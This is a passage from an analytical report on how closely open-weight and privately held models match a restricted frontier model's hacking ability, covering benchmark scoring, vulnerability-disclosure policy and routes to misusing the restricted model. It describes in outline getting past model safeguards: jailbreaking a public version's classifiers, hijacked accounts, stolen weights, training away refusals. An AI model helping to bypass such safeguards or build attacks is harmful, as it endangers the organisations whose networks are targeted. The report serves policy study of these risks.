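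Kimi K3 did much better on The Last Ones, where it reached step 17 of 32 on average. GLM-5.2 averaged step 11, and the best US models averaged 28.5. Kimi K3 completed all 32 steps in one of its ten runs, while the two strongest publicly available closed models did so in six and seven out of ten. UK AISI / CAISI conclude that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once it is given access. The test range has no defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms, and a path to the goal built in, so the result does not extend to well-guarded networks.

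The security research firm Irregular ran Kimi K3 on its own computers and found a similar pattern. It reported in *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* that the model did well on short technical tasks and was the first open-weight model to solve any scenario in CyScenarioBench, a set of attacks with several dependent stages. GLM-5.2 had often completed the early stages but never a whole scenario. On FrontierCyber, where models search real software for new flaws, Kimi K3 made progress but produced no verified result.

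Irregular notes that every publicly evaluated model scored zero on CyScenarioBench at the end of 2025, and that closed models recorded their first successes in early 2026. Measured by first success, Kimi K3 was about half a year behind the closed models. But solving a scenario once is a lenient standard, and Epoch AI lists Mythos Preview as completing 29.2% of its runs on the same suite.

### Putting different tests on one scale

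The same model can be four months behind on one test and seven on another, so CAISI combines many tests into a single score. It uses item response theory, a method from school examinations that estimates every pupil's ability and every question's difficulty together, from a table of who got what right. Getting hard questions right suggests that a pupil is able, and the method judges how hard a question is by which pupils get it right.

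In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the pupils are models and the questions are test tasks. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the model's chance of success p is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

The odds of success, p / (1 − p), equal e^(θ − δ), where p is the probability of success, θ is the model's ability and δ is the task's difficulty. A model whose ability equals the task's difficulty therefore succeeds half the time. A given gap in ability between two models changes the odds by the same factor on every task, easy or hard. CAISI scales ability so that a 400-point gap corresponds to a tenfold difference in the odds.

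If a leading model solves a task half the time, its odds of success are 1 to 1. A model 400 points below it has odds of 1 to 10, or one success in 11 attempts (9%). A model 200 points below has odds of about 1 to 3.2, or 24%. On an easier task that the leader solves 99% of the time, the leader's odds are 99 to 1. The model 400 points below has odds of 9.9 to 1, so it still succeeds 91% of the time. The same 400-point difference in ability therefore produces a gap in success rate of 41 percentage points on the harder task and 8 on the easier one.

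The same calculation can convert scores into a gap in points. On CTF-Archive, CAISI's set of practice break-ins in which the model must retrieve a hidden string, Mythos Preview scored 65.6% and GLM-5.2 scored 39.3%. Their odds of success are therefore 1.9 and 0.65, and the ratio of about 2.9 converts to roughly 190 points. The ExploitBench scores of 57.2% and 21.4% convert to about 280 points. These conversions are rough, because CAISI fits its model to individual tasks and ExploitBench gives partial credit, but they show that the size of the gap depends on the kind of task.

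CAISI converts points into months by drawing a straight line through the scores of successive record-holding US models, beginning with OpenAI's o1. If the line rose by 50 points a month (an invented figure), a model 200 points below it would be four months behind. CAISI found GLM-5.2 similar to Opus 4.6 on cyber tasks, which agrees with AISI's estimate of four months. Across all subjects, CAISI found GLM-5.2 level with a model six months older. CAISI also reports that DeepSeek V4 Pro, which AISI had found five months behind on narrow cyber tasks, was about eight months behind across five subjects. Open-weight models seem to have caught up faster in cyber security than elsewhere, so a general estimate of how far China trails will probably overstate the cyber lag.

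A single ability score can't describe models with different strengths. GPT-5.5 scored higher than Mythos Preview on CTF-Archive (70.5% to 65.6%) but lower on ExploitBench (40.7% to 57.2%). The formula treats results that don't fit a single ranking as noise. Kimi K3's aggregate score has a further weakness because the institutes had to estimate it from ExploitBench alone.

Epoch AI built a cyber index from about fifteen tests, most of which measure how well a model constructs exploits, and used it to compare Mythos Preview with the level that steady progress would have predicted for a new model in April 2026. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5. A seven-month lead over the trend means that the leading models together would have been expected to reach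 that level in about November 2026, not that every rival was seven months behind.

### Why close scores can hide a large gap

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company considered the model so capable at exploiting flaws that it held back the weights for two weeks of safety testing. The model uses the same base as GLM-5.2, and all of its improvement came from further training. In its model card, *GLM-5.3*, Z.ai calls the model the state of the art for vulnerability discovery on the CyberGym test.

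According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, ahead of Anthropic's Mythos 5 at 83.8% and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 83.6%. CyberGym tests models on 1,507 past vulnerabilities, so the lead over Mythos 5 is about ten tasks. The test is also saturated, meaning the best models are close to the highest achievable score. Epoch AI found that about 5% of the tasks cannot be solved because they describe the flaw too vaguely, and it suspects that the highest achievable score is below 95%. Frontier models can make the software crash in more than 95% of the tasks, but a crash counts only if the intended flaw causes it, which the instructions do not make clear.

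In CyberGym, models also receive a description of each flaw and have to write an input that triggers it, so the benchmark doesn't test discovery in the usual sense. A model could do this perfectly and still be poor at searching a large codebase for flaws. Z.ai's claim is therefore true of the leaderboard, but it is weak evidence about whether GLM-5.3 finds flaws as well as Mythos 5.

The two models perform differently on harder tests. The table shows the main comparisons between GLM-5.3 and the Mythos models. The ExploitGym figures come from eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, and the count of complete exploits comes from Kumari (2026), *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*.

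| Test and measure | GLM-5.3 | Mythos model | Published by |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym, share of flaws triggered | 84.5% | Mythos 5: 83.8% | Z.ai |
| ExploitBench, share of capabilities reached | 54.4% | Mythos 5: 78.0% | Z.ai |
| ExploitBench, attempts that ended in a complete exploit | 50 of 410 | Mythos Preview: 56 of 410 | Anthropic |
| ExploitGym, attacks completed within six hours | 130 | Mythos 5: 247 | Z.ai |

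Judged by CyberGym alone, an open-weight model has overtaken the restricted one. On ExploitBench, it falls well short of Mythos 5 but nearly matches the older Mythos Preview. Anthropic's finding that GLM-5.3 came close carries weight because the company has some reason to play down a competitor's model, but the finding also supports the company's argument that models like this need stronger safeguards.

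A model's results on a single test can differ widely depending on how they are counted. On ExploitBench, Mythos Preview reached 57.2% of the capabilities in CAISI's tests. It achieved arbitrary code execution on 21 of 41 flaws (51%) when Anthropic counted the best of six trials, and produced a complete exploit in 56 of 410 attempts (14%) in Anthropic's later comparison. A model gets more credit if it needs to succeed only once in six tries than if every failure counts. Comparing GLM-5.3's 12% of attempts with Mythos Preview's 51% of flaws would therefore show a large gap, largely because the two figures are counted differently.

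Two versions of a model can also share a name. Anthropic let some testers evaluate an early checkpoint of Mythos Preview, a copy saved partway through development, before it gave partners the stronger version in April. Epoch AI found the early version very close to GPT-5.5, which explains why some commentators, who had figures for that version, saw no difference between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. On Epoch AI's index, the April version was about four months of progress ahead of GPT-5.5.

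Weak elicitation makes a lag look longer than it is. AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open-weight models and thinks it slightly underestimated them. In CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2, a prompt from Z.ai that specified the answer's format raised mathematics scores by 5% to 10%. On ExploitBench, one model other than Mythos Preview achieved arbitrary code execution on two flaws, but only inside a company's proprietary software. Attackers who spend weeks adapting a model to one kind of target may get more from it than an institute that tests it for a few days.

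Memory can make a trailing model seem closer to the leading one than it is. When Irregular tested how well GLM-5.3 finds flaws in open-source code, code that the model had reconstructed from memory contributed to roughly 80% of the successful runs that the researchers examined, according to Qazinform's *Chinese AI model raises cybersecurity concerns in new tests*. The test instructions did not forbid this. But a model that remembers a later, repaired version of a file could find the flaw by comparing the two versions, which it could not do for a flaw nobody has found yet. Closed models have this problem too, so it shortens the apparent lag only if the trailing model relies on memory more than the leading one does.

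### When an open-weight equal of Mythos Preview was due

If AISI's estimated lag of 4 to 7 months holds, open-weight models would match Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, between August and November 2026. However, AISI measured that lag by matching open-weight models to closed ones released no later than February, before Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought a jump in ability. AISI warns that its result does not predict whether open-weight models will make the same jump.

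Epoch AI's index suggests a later date. If progress had been steady, leading models would have reached Mythos Preview's level in about November 2026. An open-weight developer 4 to 7 months behind that trend would reach it between March and June 2027. Using Epoch AI's full interval of 3 to 13 months instead of the single figure of 7 months widens the range to November 2026 through December 2027.

The two projections make different assumptions about how followers catch up. The earlier dates apply if, once a leader has shown that something is possible, others can copy it in the usual time, whether by working out the method, hiring people who know it or training on the leader's outputs. The later dates apply if followers must build up computing power, data and skill at their own steady rate, and so need extra time to match a leap by the leader. Both projections assume that a lag estimated from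 a handful of models will persist, that somebody will publish the weights, and that a model which equals Mythos Preview on tests also equals it in an attack.

The outcome falls between the two, depending on the measure. Z.ai released GLM-5.3's weights in August, a little under five months after the Mythos Preview announcement. On complete exploits against V8, GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos Preview, which supports the earlier projection. In Anthropic's analysis of the model, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) write that models like Mythos Preview "have now arrived". Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as capable as GLM-5.2 at developing exploits, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

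GLM-5.3 still seems to trail Mythos Preview on a broader set of targets. ExploitGym contains 898 flaws in V8, the Linux kernel and other programs. Cheng and colleagues report that Mythos Preview built working exploits for 157 of them within two hours per flaw. GLM-5.3 built working exploits for 130 with six hours per flaw. The extra time should have helped GLM-5.3, though the two runs may have differed in other ways.

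Longer operations show a wider gap, at least against the newest models. Reuters' *Chinese AI model completes complex cyberattacks in tests, raises concerns* reports that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of Irregular's 13 multi-stage scenarios at least once, the best result the firm had recorded for an open-weight model. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed 9 of 10 in a separate assessment with somewhat different tests. Mythos Preview averaged 29.2% across runs on the same suite as GLM-5.3. GLM-5.3's 3 of 13, or 23%, is lower even under a more generous count, which treats a scenario as solved after a single success.

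Reuters adds that CAISI put GLM-5.3 about four months behind the leading US systems. Four months before August is April, but GLM-5.3 could still be well behind Mythos Preview. If CAISI matched it to a particular April model, that model could be GPT-5.5, which was much weaker than Mythos Preview at building exploits. If CAISI read the figure off the trend line, GLM-5.3 would be at the level expected in April, and Mythos Preview was well above that level.

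By the end of August, attackers could probably download a model close to Mythos Preview at turning a known browser flaw into an attack, but not one close to it across the full range of targets or in long operations inside a network. In the Vals test in November, an open-weight DeepSeek model came fairly close to OpenAI's restricted model. This suggests that the gap in long operations was also closing, although the test did not include Mythos Preview.

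### How long defenders had to prepare

AISI treats the lag as a preparation window, the time defenders with access to the best closed models have to act before others get the same ability without safeguards. For exploit development against V8, Project Glasswing's partners had a little under five months, plus the weeks when some of them had used the model before April. A hospital or small software company outside the programme had no such access, so it benefited only if a partner found a flaw in software it used, the maintainer fixed the flaw, and the organisation installed the fix in time.

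After a flaw is found, the maintainer has to patch it and customers have to install the patch, so the useful time for finding flaws is shorter than the lag. If a partner finds a flaw one month into a five-month window, the maintainer takes two months to publish a patch, and customers take up to three more to install it, the last customers are exposed for a month after the open-weight model arrives. Anthropic's update in May suggests that such delays were common.

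An open-weight model that can exploit known flaws makes the last of these stages more dangerous. Anthropic's researchers gave GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller version of the model, public information about a recently disclosed Chrome flaw and another known one. According to Kumari, it combined the two flaws into a working exploit after eight hours of computing, which cost $20.40 and needed 20 minutes of human attention.

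The length of the window also depends on the attacker. Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones in one of ten runs in July, which may be enough for a criminal who can try many poorly defended companies and doesn't care which attempt works. Someone who wants to enter one well-guarded network unnoticed needs a model that rarely fails, and closed models were still well ahead in reliability in the tests.

### What forecasters expected

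Anthropic made one of the clearest forecasts in May 2026, when Cheng and colleagues wrote that they expected Mythos-level models to become widely available within 6 to 12 months, or between November 2026 and May 2027. Four months later, its researchers announced that such models had arrived. By that judgement, they arrived at least two months earlier than forecast, and closer to three counting from the release of GLM-5.3's weights. The forecast looks more accurate if "Mythos-level" includes performance on ExploitGym and long operations, where GLM-5.3 had not caught up.

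David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said in June that the United States led China by only six to nine months, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate*. This agrees well with CAISI's estimates of the lag in AI generally, which were six months for GLM-5.2 and eight for DeepSeek V4 Pro. But it overstated the lag in cyber security, which CAISI put at about four months for both GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3. Someone applying Sacks's figure to Mythos Preview would have expected a Chinese equal between October 2026 and January 2027, and would have been surprised by GLM-5.3's exploit scores in August.

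In June, Z.ai's founder, Jie Tang, said his company would probably have an open model that rivals Anthropic's Fable before the end of the year, Axios reported. Within two months, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 came close in programming. It ranked second to Fable 5 on FrontierSWE, a test of difficult software projects, when it ran inside Anthropic's coding agent, according to the business news site KrASIA. In exploit development, it was well behind Mythos 5, the model underneath Fable 5, scoring 54.4% on ExploitBench compared with Mythos 5's 78.0%.

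## Private and state-held models that outsiders cannot test

Testers could measure how far GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 trailed because they could run both models. They can't run a model that a security company, an intelligence agency or a rival laboratory keeps to itself, so analysts rely on indirect signs: what the holder claims, how much computing power it has, which flaws it reports, which contests it wins, what attacks turn up, and what governments reveal from secret intelligence. Each sign also has ordinary causes, so it is evidence of a hidden equal only to the extent that it would be less likely without one.

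This kind of inference sometimes works. Five days before the Mythos Preview announcement, an observer correctly inferred that Anthropic had an undisclosed system, but could not tell how good it was.

### 360's "version of Mythos"

The best-documented claim to a private equal comes from 360 Digital Security Group, part of the Beijing antivirus company Qihoo 360. In the weeks around the Mythos Preview announcement, 360 said its AI agents, working together, had found close to 1,000 unknown flaws in total. According to SecurityWeek's *Chinese Cybersecurity Firm’s AI Hacking Claims Draw Comparisons to Claude Mythos*, more than 50 were high-severity flaws in products such as Windows, Microsoft Office and Android. 360 also took first place at this year's Tianfu Cup, a major Chinese hacking contest, and said the agents had contributed to about half of the flaws it found there.

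Eugenio Benincasa, who studies Chinese hacking at ETH Zurich, reviewed 360's Chinese-language announcements in a post for the research group Natto Thoughts on 22 April. He thought the system was significant but did not yet match the reasoning Anthropic had described. He found it closer to Google's Big Sleep, which speeds up separate stages of the search for flaws but does not run the whole search by itself. In a Bloomberg story carried by Insurance Journal (2026), he added that the technology was maturing even if 360 had overstated some of its results. He could not run 360's system or Anthropic's, so he was comparing the companies' descriptions of them.

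Outsiders can partly check two of the flaws. 360 says its agent took minutes to locate CVE-2026-32190, an Office flaw that had gone unnoticed for about eight years. (A CVE number identifies a flaw in a public catalogue.) An attacker could use the flaw to take over a computer when someone opens a malicious document. Huanqiu's *360发现全球高危漏洞 漏洞挖掘智能体首次披露*, a Chinese news report that follows the company's account, says Microsoft thanked 360 for the discovery. *PT-2026-32845 · Microsoft · 365 Apps For Enterprise+1* (2026), from the security company Positive Technologies, lists Guang Gong and two others as the finders.

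The flaw is real, and 360 probably found it. But Gong was a leading exploit developer long before AI agents could do this work. In 2019, while working at 360, he earned more than $200,000 from Google for an attack on its Pixel 3 phone. The public record doesn't show whether the agent searched all of Office or only a part that Gong's team had chosen. "Minutes" may also cover only the successful run, as the $50 figure for Mythos Preview's OpenBSD flaw did.

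The second flaw, CVE-2026-24293, is in the core of Windows, and Microsoft credits its discovery to researchers from Taiwan and South Korea. SecurityWeek takes this as a reason to doubt 360. However, two teams may have found the same flaw and Microsoft credited one of them. The mismatch weakens 360's claim but does not refute it.

The contest result is also hard to interpret. *From World Champions to State Assets*, an earlier War on the Rocks essay by Benincasa, describes how China relies on a fairly small pool of elite civilian hackers to find important flaws. Teams from 360 won the first three Tianfu Cups, from 2018 to 2020, before language models could do such work, so a win in 2026 could be expected even without a new model. *Do the Chinese now have their own Claude Mythos?*, an article on the German site it-daily, reports that the third-placed team also said it had relied on AI.

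### What 3,432 flaws would show

In June, Zhou Hongyi, founder of the Chinese cybersecurity firm 360, presented a tool called Tulongfeng as "China's version of Mythos", according to AsiaOne's *China's 360 says it has developed tools to match Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The company said the tool had found 3,432 flaws, of which Chinese authorities had confirmed 105, or about 3%. The rest may be real flaws that nobody has reviewed, or may include many false alarms. Reuters could not verify the figures, and The Decoder's *Chinese cybersecurity firm builds AI tools to rival Mythos* found no independent tests.

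In April, outsiders could not check most of the flaws Anthropic said it had found either. SecurityWeek notes that critics had found only a few dozen catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic, and only one credited specifically to Project Glasswing. But Mozilla, which makes Firefox, said Mythos had helped it find more than 270 flaws in the browser. No comparable foreign organization has backed 360's total.

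Even if all 3,432 flaws are real, they need not have come from a model as strong as Mythos. *Transferable Self-Evolving Playbooks for Agentic Security Auditing* (Wang, Ng and colleagues, 2026) divides an AI security-auditing system into a model, a harness that lets the model use tools and work through a long task, and a playbook of expert procedures. A long list of flaws could be due to any of the three. *FuzzingBrain V2* (Sheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built by university researchers that found 29 confirmed, previously unknown flaws. Tencent's *Discovering 33 zero-day vulnerabilities* (2026) makes a similar claim for agents the Chinese technology company had been developing since 2023.

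Benchmark scores can reflect an agent's software as well as its model. CGAIG's *Fudan Team Ranks Second Globally in Latest International AI Cybersecurity Benchmark* (2026) reports that an agent from Fudan University scored 91.2% on CyberGym in August. That beat Mythos 5, but the agent's software may account for the difference, so the score doesn't show that the university has a better model than Anthropic.

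Zhou himself said that Chinese models were still 20% to 30% behind in basic ability. 360 claims to make up the difference by combining models with security expertise, databases of known flaws and automated tools. Zhou's admission is more believable than his boast because people usually have little reason to admit that they are behind, although it also suits a company that sells the expertise. If he is right, 360's equal to Mythos is a weaker model used by experts. Its total would still not show whether the system builds exploits as well as Mythos does. Huanqiu says that the agents also automate part of exploit building, but gives no success rate.

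Asked to take 360's word for it, Mowshowitz replied, "But why would you believe them?" Zhou has customers to win, and he belongs to China's top political advisory body. The Decoder reports that he also talks about such tools in the language of nuclear deterrence. Deterrence only works if rivals believe the weapon exists. A state that wanted to spy with such a system would have reason to keep quiet about it. Public claims and silence are therefore both weak evidence of whether someone has an equal.

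Independent testing would help, but 360 offers the tool only to selected domestic partners, according to *第一时间解读:360公司推出针对Claude Mythos的回应性产品*, a note from the research firm Gartner (Chen, Zhao and Yu, 2026). Most Chinese companies can use neither this tool nor Mythos.

### Who learns of a flaw first

How useful 360's system is to the Chinese state depends on what happens to the flaws it finds. Benincasa says Chinese law makes researchers report flaws to government agencies, which can use them for break-ins. The main regulation, in force since September 2021, is somewhat narrower. It requires makers of network products to report a flaw to the industry ministry within two days of learning about it. It encourages independent researchers to report flaws and bars them from passing unpublished details to foreign organisations other than the product's maker. A company as close to the state as 360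 has good reason to report anyway. Huanqiu says 360 sent both the Office and Windows flaws to the national vulnerability database.

*How China turned a prize-winning iPhone hack against the Uyghurs* (Patrick Howell O'Neill, MIT Technology Review, 2021) describes an older case involving the same company and contest. Qixun Zhao, a 360 researcher, won $200,000 at the first Tianfu Cup in November 2018 for an attack on the iPhone. Apple fixed the flaws in January 2019. In the two months before the fix, hackers used the attack to spy on Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority in China. The US government concluded that it was the attack from the contest.

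For this reason, Benincasa thinks the reporting rules may matter more than whether 360's system equals Mythos. Suppose 360's system finds half as many serious flaws as Mythos would, but an intelligence agency sees each one weeks before the software's maker can fix it. The agency could gain more from this weaker system than a foreign attacker would from a stronger one whose findings went straight to the makers. We can infer from the rules who would benefit from a Chinese equal, but they are not evidence that one exists.

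### What computing power can rule out

Training a leading model from scratch takes a very large number of advanced chips, as well as buildings and electricity for them. Chip orders, construction and power use are hard to hide completely. A criminal gang almost certainly could not train a model equal to Mythos this way, and the United States has restricted China's access to the best chips since 2022.

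Some ways to get a capable model take less computing power, however. A state could take a published model and train it further in private, as Z.ai did with its own base model to make GLM-5.3. This takes far fewer chips than training a new base model. A state could also train its model on a stronger model's answers, which is called distillation. Axios reported that the security company Graphistry suspected GLM-5.2 was partly distilled from GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, although nobody has proved this. Someone with stolen weights needs only enough chips to run the model.

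A large stock of chips does not show what its owner uses them for, since the same machines can serve a chatbot or train a model that has nothing to do with hacking. Computing power is therefore more useful for ruling out possible holders of an equivalent model than for identifying actual ones, and it does little to rule out large states.

### Models that rival laboratories have not released

The other leading AI companies are the most likely to hold an equal model privately, because every developer has a model before it releases it. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it seven months later, in March 2023. It announced o3 with test scores in December 2024 and released it almost four months later. Mythos Preview was private for at least some weeks. In June 2026, OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners first, according to Cyber Security 360's *Anche la Cina sviluppa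 l'AI per la cyber*.

These intervals start at different points. GPT-4's begins when training ended, while o3's begins when OpenAI announced the model, which it had already had for a while. A model may also change before release. The o3 that went on sale scored lower on the ARC-AGI reasoning test than the version OpenAI had shown in December, so tests of a released model can understate what the laboratory had earlier.

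Outsiders can still use the intervals to estimate when a rival first had an equal. Suppose a rival releases one three months after the restricted model's announcement. If it had used the model internally for two months, it first had an equal one month after the announcement. If it had used the model internally for four months, it already had an equal on the day of the announcement, though no outsider could have known then. A capability lag measured from release dates would be three months in both cases.

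GPT-5.5 was on sale within a month of the Mythos Preview announcement on 7 April. OpenAI must have needed some weeks to test it, so it very probably had some version of the model by the date of the announcement. That version was not a full equal of Mythos Preview, since even the released GPT-5.5 was worse at building exploits. But Anthropic was probably not alone in having a model close to that level.

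A rival laboratory's private model adds little to the danger from criminals while it stays private. The laboratory has no obvious reason to break into hospitals, and its model would reach criminals only through theft or misuse by staff. The model matters more for estimating how long a restriction will remain effective. If the rival plans to sell an equally capable model with weak safeguards in two months, the restriction gives defenders about two months, however carefully the first developer guards its own model. The first developer usually has to guess at the rival's plans.

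### Attacks in the wild and secret intelligence

An attack can show that somebody has a powerful tool, but investigators usually see only the exploit and the damage, not the model. They may suspect AI because of the style of the code or the speed of the operation, but a skilled team could have written the same code, and a careful attacker can remove the traces.

In May 2026, Google's threat researchers confirmed the first known case of criminals using AI to find an unknown flaw, build an exploit for it and use it in an attack, according to Creative Collaboration's *AI finds 10,000 vulnerabilities. China is copying the models* (2026). The flaw let the attackers get around two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. The article says they used a frontier model, one of the most capable available. This is good evidence that criminals can get useful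 help from AI, but not that a hidden equal exists, because they may have used a public model or got past its safeguards.

Attackers' choice of tools can also suggest what they lack. In 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it identified as backed by the Chinese state had used Claude against about 30 organisations. To use Claude, the hackers had to send their work to an American company that could watch them and close their accounts. They would have had little reason to take that risk if they had an equally good private model, so the group probably did not have one in 2025. Another Chinese agency might have had one and not shared it.

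Governments may know more than outsiders, since an informant, an intercepted message or a copy of a rival's test results could settle what outsiders can only guess at. Cyber Security 360 reports that a US executive order of 2 June 2026 provides for classified benchmarks of leading models' cyber capabilities and for voluntary early government access to the most sensitive models. Officials could then compare unreleased American models with each other, but would still need spies or cooperation to compare them with a Chinese one.

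The public hears only the conclusions of officials, who may want tighter export controls or looser rules at home. David Sacks's estimate of China's lag need not reflect inside knowledge, since CAISI published similar figures. Officials who know of a hidden equal may keep quiet to protect the source, so outsiders can infer very little from their silence.

### When governments keep a flaw secret

Governments faced a similar problem with software flaws long before AI models could find them. When an intelligence agency finds an unknown flaw, it can tell the maker, who will fix it, or keep it secret and use it to spy. If the agency keeps it secret and a hostile state finds the same flaw, the agency's own country leaves its citizens exposed. The United States decides such cases through its Vulnerabilities Equities Process. Under the charter that the White House published in November 2017, officials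 are to consider, among other things, how likely threat actors are to discover or learn of the flaw.

Two studies from 2017 reached very different estimates of how often a second party finds the same flaw. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, by Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the research organisation RAND, studied just over 200 exploits that a private group had kept secret. It estimated that after a year, outsiders had found and published about 5.7% of the flaws in a stockpile. On average, an exploit and its flaw lasted 6.9 years after the flaw's discovery. *Taking Stock*, by Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris, used records of more than 4,300 flaws in software such as the browsers Firefox and Chrome and the phone system Android. It estimated that 15% to 20% of flaws have at least two independent discoverers within a year.

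If a government keeps 50 flaws secret, RAND's rate implies that about three will become public in a year, while Herr and colleagues' rate implies that somebody else will find eight to ten. An official could reasonably keep a flaw secret at RAND's rate but disclose it at the higher one.

The studies looked at different flaws and counted different events. RAND's exploits came from specialists who had little interest in flaws that anyone could find. Herr and colleagues studied popular products, where duplicates are more likely because many researchers search the same code with similar tools, often for a reward. RAND counted a flaw as found again only when somebody made it public, while Herr and colleagues counted separate reports to the maker, including those made before the flaw was public. Their count could miss later rediscoveries, because people stop reporting a flaw once the maker has fixed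 it.

Neither study could count the case that worries governments most, in which two states find the same flaw and both keep it secret. RAND's rate therefore probably underestimates how often a rival knows about a secret flaw. The other rate may be too high for the obscure flaws that agencies prefer to keep. Both rates also come from searches by people and older tools. If several teams now run similar models over the same code, they will probably find the same flaws more often.

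These rediscovery rates can't give the probability that somebody has an equal of Mythos. Two people who find the same flaw have the same thing, but two models that are equally good at finding flaws can differ greatly in how well they exploit them. Developers also build models on purpose, and their progress depends roughly on their computing power and know-how, whereas a researcher usually doesn't know in advance which flaws exist. The trend in model progress is therefore more useful than a rediscovery rate for predicting the next model.

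Disclosing a flaw and releasing a model also have different results. A government that reports a flaw lets the maker fix it, and the flaw becomes useless once everyone has installed the fix. A company that releases a model gives its abilities to attackers as well as defenders, and no patch can take them back. If others are likely to find a flaw, that is a strong reason to disclose it. Withholding a model also protects people less when others are likely to have an equal one, but releasing it does not remove the danger as a patch does.

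### What it means that no wave of attacks has come

Some people take the lack of a visible wave of AI-driven attacks as a sign that nobody hostile has an equal model. The strength of this inference depends on who would have the model. Criminal gangs make money by attacking many victims, who notice when their files are locked or their money is gone. If many gangs had an unrestricted Mythos and knew how to use it, somebody would probably see the results within months.

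A state may prefer to use the same ability rarely. An exploit loses most of its value once the target notices it and the maker fixes the flaw, so an agency might save its best ones for a few important targets or for a war. Exploits in RAND's data lasted 6.9 years on average, which shows that a skilled group can keep them secret for a long time. In the iPhone case, the public did not learn where the attack had come from until more than two years after the hackers used it.

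In 2014 Michael Daniel, then the White House's cybersecurity coordinator, listed the questions officials ask before they keep a security flaw secret. One is how likely they would be to know if someone else was exploiting it. They would very likely notice a wave of ransomware, but they may be very unlikely to notice a handful of quiet break-ins by a foreign intelligence service.

The holder of a hidden model also has reason to attack sooner than a state with only a few valuable flaws would. A holder that uses an exploit may lose the flaw behind it, but still has the model, which can look for another. And if Project Glasswing and similar programmes are fixing flaws quickly, a state that waits may find that its best exploits no longer work. The absence of known attacks by states is therefore slightly better evidence of what they hold than it was before such models existed, though it is still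 weak.

Silence can also mean that people have a tool but don't yet know how to use it. In June, hackers on Russian-language forums were already discussing how easily they could get past GLM-5.2's safeguards. Yet Jason Baker of the security firm GuidePoint told Axios that many of the AI-written exploits and malware researchers had found in real use weren't very good. He thought attackers wanted to use AI on a large scale but most lacked the skill. GLM-5.2 was not the equal of Mythos Preview, but anyone could download it, and no great wave of attacks had followed by then. A similar delay could keep a stronger model from being noticed for a while, even if criminals had it.

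## The restricted model itself without its restrictions

An attacker doesn't need a rival model if they can use the restricted one. They might take over a vetted customer's account, steal the model's weights, train another model on its answers, or get past the safeguards on a public version. All of these except stealing the weights require sending requests to the developer's service, which gives the developer a chance to notice the attacker.

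### One model with two sets of safeguards

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with different safeguards, on 9 June 2026. In its launch post, Anthropic said that Fable 5's safeguards redirected questions to Opus 4.8 in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Mythos 5 lacks those safeguards in some areas, and only a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers could use it.

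Anthropic later published a list of what Fable 5's classifiers should block. The classifiers should block all requests for ransomware, other malware or sabotage of power and water systems, because attackers gain far more from these than defenders do. They should also block work that security professionals do every day, such as developing exploits or breaking into a client's network to test it. They should allow debugging, patching and log analysis.

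Anthropic wants to stop Fable 5 from finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models can't find, while letting it find the rest. The right restrictions therefore depend on what other models can do. If an open-weight model becomes able to find a certain kind of vulnerability, blocking Fable 5 from finding it protects nobody and deprives defenders of a useful tool. The classifiers also have to assess a request before anyone knows how obscure the vulnerability is, so they are bound to block some requests they should allow and allow some they should block.

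An attacker who took over a Mythos 5 account could use most of the model's capabilities until the account was closed. Anthropic might not notice quickly. It says a legitimate break-in test differs from a real attack only in who is doing the work and with whose permission, and an attacker using a security company's account would appear to be an authorized tester.

The risk grows with the number of customers. Project Glasswing began with about 50 organisations, and by June Anthropic had extended Mythos to several hundred, according to TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic launches derivative version of Mythos model with Claude Fable 5*. If each organisation had a 1% chance per year of letting an attacker in (an invented figure), independently of the others, the chance of at least one doing so in a year would be about 40% with 50 organisations and 95% with 300.

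Outsiders gained access to Mythos Preview in April, when few organisations had it. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) reports that they used information from a data breach, but does not identify them or describe what they did with the model. Using the model through someone else's access is much less serious than copying it, because Anthropic can cut off that access.

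### Stealing the weights

Someone who stole the model's weights would have the closest possible equal to it. They could run the model without Fable 5's classifiers and train away its refusals, as with an open-weight model, but would not get Anthropic's later improvements.

Anthropic's best chance of noticing a theft would be while it was happening, because the weights of a leading model are a very large file that the thief has to move out of the network. Once the copy was running elsewhere, Anthropic would see none of its use.

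How likely a theft is depends on who is trying. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND, defines five security levels by the attackers each should stop. Level 1 should stop amateurs, and level 2 professionals who go after easy targets. Level 3 should stop criminal syndicates and insiders. Level 4 should stop the standard operations of leading state hackers, and level 5 the top-priority operations of the most capable states. A developer at level 3 could therefore keep its model from criminals but perhaps not from a foreign intelligence service. Nevo and colleagues thought no company could reach level 5 at the time, and doing so would probably take help from national security agencies.

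### Training another model on its answers

Distillation gives the attacker an imitation of the original model. The imitation is limited by what the original's answers contain and by how much of that the attacker's own model can learn.

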